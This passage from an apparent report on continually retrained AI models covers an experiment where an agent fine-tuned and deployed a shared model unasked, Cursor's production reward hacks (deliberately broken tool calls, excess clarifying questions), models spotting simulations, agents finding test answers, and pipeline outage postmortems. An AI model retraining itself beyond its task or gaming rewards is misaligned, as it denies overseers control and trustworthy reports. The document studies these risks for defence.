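A team might sensibly let an agent deploy models so that it can restore an old version at night, and let it train models so that it can run experiments. But the person who granted deployment rights probably had in mind a known set of approved models, and an agent that also has training rights can deploy any model it produces. An access-control system that checks each action separately would allow both the training and the deployment.

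One could object that the operators authorised the update, because they gave the agent the weights, the training tools and the deployment path, and asked for a result without restricting the method. A human engineer with the same access might reasonably have fine-tuned the model too, and Irregular calls training a standard way to improve a model's performance. On this view, the agent did its job and whoever granted the access is at fault.

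The objection has some force as a matter of blame, but it doesn't address the control problem. Organisations often give software broader access than a task needs because narrow permissions take time to set up. The person who asked for the kelp repair may also have had authority over the translator but not the chatbot, in which case even an explicit instruction from them couldn't have authorised the whole change.

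Irregular therefore recommends controlling two things: whether the task allows changing the model, and how someone evaluates and approves the resulting model. Evaluation and approval are necessary even when the task allows the change, because a manager who agrees to fine-tuning for kelp has agreed to a purpose and can't know in advance what else the new weights will do. In practice, this means requiring approval of the specific checkpoint before it is used, with tests chosen by everyone who depends on it.

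### How much a constructed experiment can show

Irregular built an environment that favoured retraining. The agent had everything it needed in one place, whereas many companies would keep training tools and deployment rights away from a maintenance agent. The invented language also made changing the weights unusually attractive, because the model lacked the knowledge that the task required. An agent investigating a faulty date format or a broken database connection has much less reason to consider fine-tuning.

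The instruction also did not specify a method. The experiment is therefore evidence about what an agent does when nobody has ruled out training, not an example of an agent defying its operators.

The shared checkpoint further limits where the result applies. A company that uses a closed model through a vendor's service has no weights for its agent to overwrite, although the agent might still order a fine-tuned copy if the vendor sells them. Irregular expects shared checkpoints mainly where organisations host their own models and reuse one capable model for several jobs. It says more organisations are hosting open models to save money, protect data and keep operational control, but this doesn't establish how many also give an agent the access the experiment required.

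The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it tests models for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, reported for Blaze Media that some of the company's supposedly sealed test networks had been connected to the real internet that summer, and that the company's account of the damage was criticized as "marketing spin". This is a reason for someone else to repeat the kelp experiment, which should be fairly easy with an open model and an invented language. A few clear cases would be enough to support the central claim, that an agent can retrain its own model unasked, but claims about how often this happens would need much more evidence, including tests on tasks taken from real maintenance work.

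### Systems designed to modify themselves

Some developers design agents to change themselves, and these designs have features that the kelp agent's update lacked. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rewrites its own harness but not the model's weights. The harness is the ordinary code that surrounds a language model and handles tasks such as routing messages and storing state.

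MOSS starts from recorded failures. A periodic scan picks out parts of conversations that went badly, and users can flag others. By default a batch closes after eight such excerpts, and a start command then begins work on fixing that batch. Each attempt goes through seven stages in a fixed order:

1. Locate: diagnose the fault without proposing a fix.
2. Plan: specify which files will change and what will stay as it is.
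3. Plan-Review: approve the plan or send it back.
4. Implement: write the code as one recorded change.
5. Code-Review: compare the change with the approved plan.
6. Task-Evaluate: score the new version on four to seven points per task.
7. Verdict: decide whether the batch is fixed, needs more work, or is beyond what the model or the harness can do.

Before the scoring, MOSS builds the new version and replays the prompts that led to the original failures in temporary containers that have an isolated network and no access to users' stored data. MOSS chooses its scoring points before the first change and then locks them, so a later stage can't adjust the criteria to suit the repair.

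If the new version passes, MOSS notifies the user and waits for approval to switch to it. The user can first read the plan, the code changes and the scores. If the new version then fails a health check, MOSS restores the last working one. In a test on OpenClaw, an agent system that people use through Slack and similar channels, one cycle raised the mean score on four tasks from 0.25 to 0.61. Four tasks are too few to show how MOSS would perform in general.

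The design still has gaps. Coding agents do the reviewing and scoring as well as the editing, so one model's blind spots could affect all three, although Cai and colleagues let operators assign agents from different vendors to different roles. MOSS can also declare a batch finished because the scores have stopped improving, even if the failures haven't been fixed. The replay covers only the failures that prompted the change. If the kelp agent had followed this procedure, the replayed queries would have shown a large improvement, and no one would have noticed the lost refusal unless someone had added a test for it.

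A reviewer is more likely to spot a harmful change in code than in weights. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) relies on this difference. It keeps the underlying model fixed, confines the agent's edits to one workspace, records every change in a versioned list and undoes ineffective changes file by file. Its developers still describe it as a research prototype with incomplete guardrails.

Work from November 2026 tries to bring some of this openness to the weights themselves. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent edits one layer of its own network directly, without the usual training. The edit is a rank-one update, which has the form

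W′ = W + uvᵀ

where W is the layer's table of weights and u and v are two lists of numbers. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the update can alter all 16 million weights, but the 8,000 numbers in u and v describe it completely. Subtracting uvᵀ restores the old layer, apart from rounding errors. The edited agent completed more of its tasks in fewer steps over thousands of test episodes that it had not seen before. Of the four model sizes tried, only the one with 27 billion parameters found an edit that held up, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) likewise reports success only at scale.

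The kind of fine-tuning the kelp agent used leaves no such compact description unless the agent uses a method like LoRA and keeps the added weights separate. Even a compact edit reveals little about its side effects, because nobody can tell from u and v whether the model will still refuse a dangerous request. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* names independent validation as one of the central constraints on self-improving systems, but ordinary oversights can undermine that independence. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* found that some coding benchmarks gave agents a repository whose version history still contained material meant to be hidden from them. An agent that can search its surroundings may find the answers to its own test, so whoever validates a self-made update has to keep the test questions out of the agent's reach.

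## Observations of deployed systems that are updated from live use

Irregular built its kelp experiment to see whether an agent would retrain a model. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models, frequently retrains models from live use as part of its product. It has described two such systems, Tab and Composer, and is unusually open about what went wrong with Composer, but these accounts come from the company that sells the systems.

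### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab suggests a programmer's next edit as they type, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. Cursor reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

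If the 28% is a relative increase, the two figures almost cancel out. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 30% of them:

| | Suggestions | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| New model | 790 | 303 | 487 |

Programmers accept about as many suggestions as before, so they benefit mostly from fewer interruptions. But a model can also raise its acceptance rate by withholding difficult suggestions, and Composer later developed a similar behavior.

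### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is a larger model that works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how Cursor retrains it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (RL is reinforcement learning):

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens (word fragments) of these interactions into reward signals.
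3. A training step adjusts the weights.
4. Automatic tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint.

The cycle takes about five hours. The post doesn't mention whether anyone approves individual checkpoints. Federico Cassano, a research lead at Cursor, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output. The reward for Composer's main training run, which uses simulated tasks, is secret.

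Cursor trains on live use because simulations imitate a computer much better than they imitate the person using it. Cassano added that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation and behave differently. But in a simulation, engineers can have the model attempt a task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, while live use usually allows only one attempt, and a bad one wastes the user's time. Cursor therefore uses live training to refine a model that is already good.

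### Why Cursor prefers data from the current model

Training data are on-policy if the checkpoint being trained generated them. Data from older checkpoints can still be useful, but they have to be corrected for the difference between those checkpoints' behavior and the current model's.

Suppose an old checkpoint asked a clarifying question in 10% of conversations and edited code straight away in the other 90%, while the current one does each half the time. The usual correction multiplies each old conversation by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Questions get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and edits a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56. In 1,000 old conversations, the 100 with questions now count as much as the 900 with edits, so a few untypical users can distort the result. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

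(Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each conversation. Here it is 360, so the 1,000 old conversations are worth about as much as 360 new ones.

Jackson and colleagues also warn that older data make it easier to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps. The old checkpoint may have asked questions only when a request was ambiguous, so users welcomed them. Repeated training on those conversations would keep increasing the number of questions even after users had begun to find them annoying, because the conversations took place before the annoyance began.

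However, on-policy training uses only conversations from the latest checkpoint, so it can't include the older data that limits model collapse.

### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested its improvements to Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response latency fell by 10.3%.

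These changes are all in the desired direction, but the post gives no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If 80% of edits persisted before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the figure to 81.8%. The faster responses may also have made users more patient, in which case the measures aren't independent evidence of better code. None of the measures tests a safeguard, such as the agent asking before it deletes files.

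### Two reward hacks in production

**Broken tool calls.** Composer calls tools to read files or run terminal commands. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with a broken call, so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer then learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

A hypothetical example shows why this worked. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6. Training makes failed attempts less likely, and because probabilities must add up to one, other outputs become more likely. The pipeline never penalised broken calls, so their probability rose.

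The average reward would also have improved. Suppose 80 easy tasks average 0.6 and 20 hard ones average −0.6, for an average of 0.36. If broken calls remove all the hard tasks from the data, the average rises to 0.6, even though the model is no better at any task. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. It doesn't explain in its post how its engineers found the problem.

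**Clarifying questions.** Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. Under the same invented scoring, an edit with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.2, while a question scores zero.

Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed, so the model had no reason to stop asking more and more often. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but they haven't published the new formula. A penalty of 0.3 for each question, for example, would favour editing whenever the chance of success was above 35%. Too large a penalty would bring back the risky edits.

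### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but they argue that it is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. In live use, they write, each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", because real users notice when their work doesn't get done.

This is plausible for failures that users can see, but Cursor's two examples don't support it well. In the first, the pipeline discarded the conversations in which users had met the problem. In the second, according to the post, the company's monitoring revealed the problem, not complaints. In both cases, engineers had to find and repair the fault because users' frustration didn't correct the reward on its own.

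The argument also holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, as the post states. Even then, people may want something that harms them, as in the simulated-user experiments where a model learned to encourage vulnerable people's dangerous plans. Programmers can make a similar mistake. For example, an agent might make a failing test pass by weakening the test. A user who notices sends an angry message, but one who doesn't keeps the edit, and the system counts it as a success. Composer currently receives feedback within about an hour, whereas a security flaw may take months to be discovered. Feedback from live users therefore seems likely to remove only the cheating they can see, and could even reward the rest.

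Longer tasks might help a little. Cursor expects users to return every few hours and judge finished work, which should give clearer feedback, though less of it. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Fewer people would judge each version, and they might share the same blind spots.

### A conventional comparison: Nubank

Nubank's retraining is slower and relies on outcomes such as whether a customer repaid a loan. Almeida therefore advises leaving out recent cases whose outcome isn't known yet. Nubank has a person approve the final change and runs some further checks that Cursor's post doesn't describe.

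One check is a small set of invented cases that any reasonable model should get right. If the new model fails a case that the old model passed, something may be wrong with the training data, even if the average score has improved. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a short list of requests that it must always refuse.

Almeida also suggests keeping a control group of customers whom the model's decisions don't affect. A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants and see who repays, although it would lose money on the extra loans that default. A control group is harder to set up for a chatbot, because every conversation involves some model, but a team could keep a small group of users on a fixed reference model.

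The third precaution concerns the policy layer, the rules that turn a model's score into an action. Suppose a bank rejects anyone with a predicted default risk above 20%, and a retrained model ranks applicants in the same order but gives everyone slightly higher scores. The bank now rejects more applicants, even though the new model is just as good at telling them apart. Almeida warns that adjusting these rules can be much harder than retraining the model. The same problem occurs with language models when other software depends on the exact form of their answers.

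### What other developers disclose

The continuous updating that Cursor describes doesn't seem to be the norm, and Meta's training on heart reactions was an experiment. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) observes that developers mostly train these systems and then leave them fixed until performance declines, although recommendation systems, ride-sharing platforms and coding assistants keep receiving feedback they could learn from.

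Practical difficulties may partly explain the caution. In a 2026 conference talk, *Scaling up Continual Learning*, Ronak Malde discussed training agents on records of their work in production. Long sequences of tool calls caused particular problems, including leakage of the hints the training method gives the model.

Frontier laboratories publish some information about when their models change. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 November the company updated `chat-latest`, a name developers can use to reach the model then running in ChatGPT. It says the underlying model will be "regularly updated" and recommends the GPT-6.2 family for production use instead. The company had made a similar update in June. Anthropic's developer documentation states that the company instead gives each updated version a new name and does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing one.

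In these notices, laboratories tell developers that a version has changed, or promise that it won't. The notices don't cover whether user reactions helped train the new version, so readers can't tell from them how close a laboratory's practice is to Cursor's.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Outsiders can also test a hosted model repeatedly and compare its answers. The best-known attempt, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American covered the result under the headline *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

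A study that reported a decline in GPT-4's ability to identify prime numbers had tested it only on primes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tried 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They argued that the study had confused behaviour with capability. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to a given prompt without reducing what it could do with a better one.

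Chen and colleagues' revised paper used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, which rules out about 95% of the composites in the range. The revised test drew composites at random, so it included many even numbers and multiples of five, which the March version could recognise as composite.

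Even so, the revised figures support much of the criticism. When the prompt asked the model to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of the drop in score came from the June version no longer working through the problem.

The programming test gave a similar result. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, up from 52% for the earlier version. The code had improved, but a program that ran the model's answers directly would have stopped working, a problem similar to the one with Nubank's policy layer.

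Safeguards became stronger in GPT-4 and weaker in GPT-3.5 between March and June. Of 100 sensitive questions the models weren't supposed to answer, GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2 and then 8. The study compared two openly labelled versions of each model and didn't establish whether user feedback had caused any of the differences.

### Tracking hosted models today

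Researchers have since looked for unannounced changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a specific model from a specific provider, every hour for over four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared each day's average with the previous day's and flagged only large jumps.

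Monitoring of model endpoints found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weights models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, although about six would be expected at the average rate across all providers. The monitoring method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint and can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It is much worse at detecting small LoRA updates, which matters because LoRA training is often enough to weaken refusals.

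Because only some providers reveal these probabilities, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, searched for prompts on which two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely. Such a prompt still produces both answers when randomness is set to the minimum, and a tiny change in the weights can make one answer clearly more likely. Their monitor found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred because the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

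Both methods can detect that a system has changed, but not whether the cause was new weights, new hardware or a new system prompt. They also don't show whether the model has become more dangerous. Finding that out requires behavioural tests, which cost more and are harder to interpret.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared their October 2025 results for `gpt-5-chat-latest` with those an existing benchmark had recorded for the same model name in August. A language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories or delusions in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

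In this case the change was an improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on 3 October the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The timing suggests that this update caused the reversal but doesn't prove it. Fourteen conversations are a small sample, though a reversal of that size is unlikely to be noise.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared the ChatGPT website with the API, which researchers normally test. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 showed somewhat more on the website. Monitoring only the API may therefore miss changes that affect website users, or detect changes that don't affect them.

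Smaller changes need more careful measurement. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compared two sets of answers from an unchanged model to confirm that the test showed no difference. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. The test could detect shifts of a few percentage points.

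One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share increased. A gate that tests only with reasoning on could therefore approve a checkpoint that misbehaves when an operator turns reasoning off to save money. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause it.

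### What a pinned version guarantees

A developer who wants stability can pin a version by requesting a specific dated model instead of a name that moves to newer ones. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's 2023 promise not to change pinned models in ways that affect their outputs. No changes were detected on OpenAI's endpoints in 2025, which is consistent with that promise.

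Pinning a model fixes its weights, but changes to the infrastructure or system prompt can still affect its responses. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it had given GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality in ChatGPT by editing the system prompt. A company's guarantee that a pinned model will stay the same also doesn't bind other hosts, and the Mistral case shows that another host may route requests for an old model name to a new model.

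Pinned versions eventually expire too. *Clarification needed*, a customer's post on OpenAI's forum, relays a notice that the company will shut down several dated GPT-5 models on 10 December 2026. Anyone using one of them as a reference model will lose it that day. They can save its answers to a fixed set of questions beforehand, but they won't be able to test it on new questions afterward.

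## Incident reports from automated pipelines

Outside tests rarely reveal why a hosted model has changed. The company's engineers can look for the reason in logs and code, and after a serious failure some companies publish what they found in a report called a postmortem. These reports cover only failures that someone noticed and was willing to describe.

### Fifteen years of outages at Google

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience at Google to examine outages in one of the company's largest and oldest continuously trained pipelines. They classified each outage by whether its cause was specific to machine learning and whether it came from the system being distributed across many machines that have to coordinate their work. Most of the outages had causes that were not specific to machine learning.

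Others' counts for this analysis differ slightly. Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports 96 failures, 60 of which had causes not directly related to machine learning, leaving 36 (37.5%). McGlohon, in *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by a Google engineer, classes 30% of the outages as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems", so at least 30% fell into neither group. Perhaps the two accounts treat borderline cases differently.

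According to Huyen, the typical faults included errors by the job scheduler and incorrect joins between data from several sources. McGlohon adds poorly validated software releases and overloaded machines. Automated retraining depends on this machinery, so each run is another chance for these ordinary faults to occur.

But the classification is by cause, so an incorrect join counts as a software fault even if the pipeline trains on the joined data and the harm reaches users through the new weights. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found that errors in data transformation code often stay undetected for long periods, during which a pipeline could retrain many times. Huyen also relays an estimate from the technical head of a monitoring company that human error causes 80% of the drift its service detects. This is one person's guess, but it supports the suspicion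 that faults set off many drift alarms.

An outage in a training pipeline can also mean that retraining has stopped. McGlohon describes outages that produce no new models as well as outages that let bad models reach users. The first kind leaves an ageing checkpoint in service, which is a different problem from a harmful update, but the counts above combine the two.

The log also contains only the failures that people noticed. Huyen explains that an ordinary software failure usually produces a crash, a timeout or an error page, while a wrong prediction looks like any other output until someone measures its accuracy. If Google's engineers noticed 95% of ordinary faults and 30% of those specific to machine learning, the 60 ordinary and 36 machine learning outages they recorded would correspond to about 63 and 120 actual ones, and most failures would be specific to machine learning. These detection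 rates are invented, but *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) also suggests that such failures are common. Asked which problems they met most often in live systems, practitioners most often named poor output caused by drift, bad data or unusual cases.

### An outage with no clear beginning

*Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) tells the story of an investigation into a misbehaving model at YarnIt, an imaginary online shop. It shows how people discover the problem and decide what to blame, which counts of causes don't show. Underwood based the story on a real outage but changed the details to protect those involved, so it is better evidence of how an investigation goes than of any particular fact in it.

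YarnIt uses machine learning to rank search results and recommend products. An engineer named Gabi receives two messages, neither from an automatic alarm. Customer support has had complaints about "weird" search results for several days, and the finance team has noticed that revenue is down but can't tell where.

Gabi talks to support, finance, the model's developers, the site engineers and the retail managers. The model's configuration is stable, it has trained on new data, and the software that serves it shows no errors, so a broken or outdated model seems unlikely. Gabi and a colleague then compare 100,000 customer queries from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier and find that the queries have changed. Customers want lighter yarn because of the weather, but the shop's best supplier of light yarn has run out of almost everything. The model can't recommend goods the shop doesn't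 have, so it recommends odd substitutes.

Even when the cause is known, the start of the outage is hard to date. It could be the day the weather changed, the day the supplier ran out or the day of the first complaint. Cursor's system replaces its model every five hours. At that rate, four weeks would cover about 134 checkpoints, and an engineer would need the lineage of each to rule it out.

A drift monitor would probably have detected the change in queries and might have started a retraining run. The model had already trained on recent data, so retraining wouldn't have helped. It could also have done harm, because sales records from those weeks would show few purchases of light yarn only because there was little to buy. A model trained on them might rank light yarn too low once the supplier had restocked. The useful responses were commercial, such as finding another supplier.

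The investigation also depended on private data. Underwood recommends that engineers have no access to customers' queries by default, and that any emergency access be logged and reviewed afterwards by privacy experts. A company that deletes its logs sooner would protect its customers better but would have no logs from four weeks ago to compare.

Underwood adds that because the quality of a model's output is hard to monitor, many incidents are "detected first in public". At YarnIt, customers had been complaining for days before an engineer heard about it. *Incident Response*, a chapter of an O'Reilly book that Underwood co-wrote, says the most important difference between these incidents and other outages is their close connection to real-world events and user behaviour.

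### Cloudflare's feature file

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019. The fault lay in an automatic refresh of a file that one of its models needs, though no weights had been retrained.

As Cloudflare (2025) explains in its postmortem, the company uses a machine-learning model to score every request by whether it seems to come from a bot, meaning an automated program. The model takes its list of features, the traits it uses to make this prediction, from a configuration file. A database query rebuilds the file every few minutes, and the company sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of attack. The failure developed in four steps:

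1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on the database.
2. The query asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database to look in. After the change it also received columns from a second database, so the file filled up with duplicate features.
3. The software allowed at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, but the new file exceeded even that.
4. On the newer version of the software that routes traffic, this caused a crash, and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots turned away many real people.

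The engineers were slow to find the cause because the change was reaching the database's machines gradually. A refresh produced a bad file only if the query ran on a machine that already had the change, so the network kept failing and recovering. This looked like an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in the company's timeline, but the team didn't concentrate on the feature file until 13:37. They stopped the refresh at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had deployed an older file across the network. The last services recovered at 17:06.

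The alternating files show why testing a pipeline once is not enough. If a quarter of the database's machines had the change, a trial refresh would have produced a good file three times out of four, and an engineer could reasonably have approved it. Only a check on every file would reliably have caught the bad ones. Cloudflare's *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* describes how the company validates its models before deployment and monitors them afterwards, so the models had more protection than the file that fed them. Cloudflare now plans to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks user input, and to add more network-wide switches for turning features off. A retrained checkpoint deserves equally strict checks, even though it comes from the company's own pipeline.

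If the engineers had restored the old file while the query was still running, the next refresh could have overwritten it within five minutes. For the same reason, a team has to stop the retraining trigger before rolling back a model.

The oversized file is an imperfect parallel to a badly retrained model because it exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software. A retrained checkpoint normally has the same size and format as its predecessor, so it loads even if it behaves badly. The machines running Cloudflare's older software are a closer parallel because they kept working without errors but produced wrong scores.

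### A nightly retraining run that blocked every trade

First-hand accounts of harm from an automatic retraining run itself are scarce. The clearest recent one is *META gate retrain catastrophe* (2026), by the unnamed developer of a small trading engine. The engine looks for signals to buy options, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share. A second model estimates whether each signal is worth acting on, and the engine skips any that score below 0.55.

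At 16:00 on 20 May 2026, a scheduled job retrained the second model on the day's results. It added four trades, three of them losses, to a training set of about 400. The next morning, the new model gave every strong signal that prices would rise a score between 0.06 and 0.19. It blocked 47 signals in the first half hour, and the engine made no trades.

The developer turned off the model's veto at 09:50. Another part of the engine used the same score to decide how much to buy and had been reducing the amounts to zero, so it needed a separate switch. As with the policy layer at Nubank, the damage spread through software that relied on the exact value of the model's output.

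Four trades are about 1% of the data and should not have had this effect. The developer suspects that the step that turns the model's raw output into a probability is too sensitive to the balance of wins and losses. The release process more clearly failed, because the pipeline put the new model into service without testing it on held-out data. The developer's new rule is "Train candidates automatically; promote them manually." A candidate must also achieve a win rate of at least 55% on held-out trades, with no net loss, before anyone can promote it.

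This gate might not prevent a repeat of the failure it followed. A model that rejects every trade loses nothing, so it meets the second condition. Its win rate is undefined, so whether it meets the first condition depends on how the program handles zero divided by zero. The gate also needs a minimum number of accepted trades. Small samples make it less reliable too. If the developer held out 30% of the data, about 122 trades, a model that accepted them all and had a 50% chance of being right on each trade would still reach 55% about once in eight attempts.

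The account is one person's description of their own system, and the cost was profit the engine might have made, which is harder to establish than a loss. It is still good evidence that a routine run can change a model's behaviour overnight.

### Similar symptoms with different causes

Reports from larger companies often leave it unclear whether retraining was involved. In April 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, flagged legitimate messages from Adobe as spam for two days, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. The day after this problem ended, users noticed that messages from Gmail accounts were being quarantined. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that Microsoft had returned to the previous version of the model by 1 May. A bad update would explain why the older version worked, but either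 a person or an automated pipeline could have started that update.

In February 2026, Exchange Online again quarantined legitimate mail for a week. According to a copy of Microsoft's notice, *EX1227432* (2026), the preliminary cause was an updated rule about web addresses. Users would have had little way to distinguish this cause from that of the earlier incident.

On 24 January 2026, Gmail users found mail in the wrong categories and warnings that some messages had not been scanned for spam. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) traces the problem to a brief error in another component, after which automatic retries overloaded the spam-checking systems for hours. The symptoms might have suggested that the spam filter itself had got worse. A team whose pipeline learns from users' corrections would want to leave out data from such a day.

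A model release can also fail because of the way it reaches users. Onfido's *Delays in Document report processing (all Regions)* describes such a failure in January 2026, when the company, which checks identity documents, replaced a model all at once but introduced the software that used it gradually. Staff noticed errors after three minutes and tried to roll back by hand, but the rollback failed because of a bug in the deployment software that they hadn't known about. Eight minutes later the gradual (canary) release stopped automatically because of its high error rate, and this restored both the old software and the old model.

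| Case | Trigger | Fault | Time to detect | Means of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YarnIt (partly fictional) | Warm weather and a supplier's shortage | Odd recommendations, falling revenue | Several days, through complaints | Outside the model |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Refresh of a feature file after a database change | Too many features | 3 minutes, but over 2 hours to find the cause | Stop the refresh, restore an older file, restart |
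| Trading engine, May 2026 | Nightly retraining | Very low scores for every strong bullish signal | The next morning | Turn off the functions that used the score |
| Exchange Online, April 2025 (Gmail messages) | Unclear | Legitimate mail marked as spam | Same day, by users | Return to the earlier model within a week |
| Onfido, January 2026 | Model release | New model and software out of step | 3 minutes | Automatic reversal after a manual rollback failed |
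| Gmail, January 2026 | Temporary error in another component | Overloaded spam checks | 10 minutes | Add capacity, limit retries |

When software crashed or returned errors, people or monitors noticed within minutes. Most cases in which a model kept running but gave bad answers were discovered through users or falling results. Finding the cause is a separate difficulty, and it took Cloudflare two hours. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, concludes that monitoring is considerably weaker in diagnosis and response than in detection.

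### Which failures never become public

Cloudflare's outage was too visible to keep quiet, but smaller failures often get only a few lines on a status page. In March 2025, a fault at DataDome, which sells bot detection, increased false positives for 25 minutes. The company promised an analysis of the cause to customers only (*False positive increase*, 2025). Akamai's *Bot Manager Premier (BMP) Issues* (2026) likewise directs customers to log in for details. Detailed public accounts of a change in a model's behaviour are even rarer. This is partly why Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised OpenAI's first explanation of its GPT-4o rollback, compared the second to a good outage postmortem.

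Some failures don't even enter a company's internal records. *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021) lists events that should count as breaches of a team's reliability targets, including incomplete data, stuck training, a model that won't load and a significant change in model quality. Most of these show up in ordinary engineering measurements, but those measurements would not show that a chatbot had stopped refusing requests it should refuse. Underwood also describes as "unsolved" the question of whether a model's developers or the engineers who run the system should handle quality problems. If neither group is responsible for a problem, it may go unreported.

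A single incident report is also a poor basis for predicting the next incident. Surfing Complexity's *The danger of overreaction*, a blog post about software failures, argues that even a severe incident does nothing to improve such predictions. That is too strong when the cause is still present, as it would be if a trading engine kept deploying untested models every night. But the warning is fair for a team that adds a file size limit after reading about Cloudflare and leaves its refusals untested.

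Readers can't calculate a failure rate from incident reports alone, because the reports don't include the number of updates that went well. A team that knows its own total can estimate an upper limit on the rate, but that limit depends on how much of the harm it would notice. Suppose it has deployed 1,000 updates without noticing any harm. If p is the chance that an update causes harm that the team notices, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. The team can therefore be fairly confident that p is below about 0.3%. But if it would notice only one harmful update in ten, the same record is compatible with harm in up to 3% of updates, or about 30 of the 1,000.

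## Incident reports of chatbots whose behaviour changed

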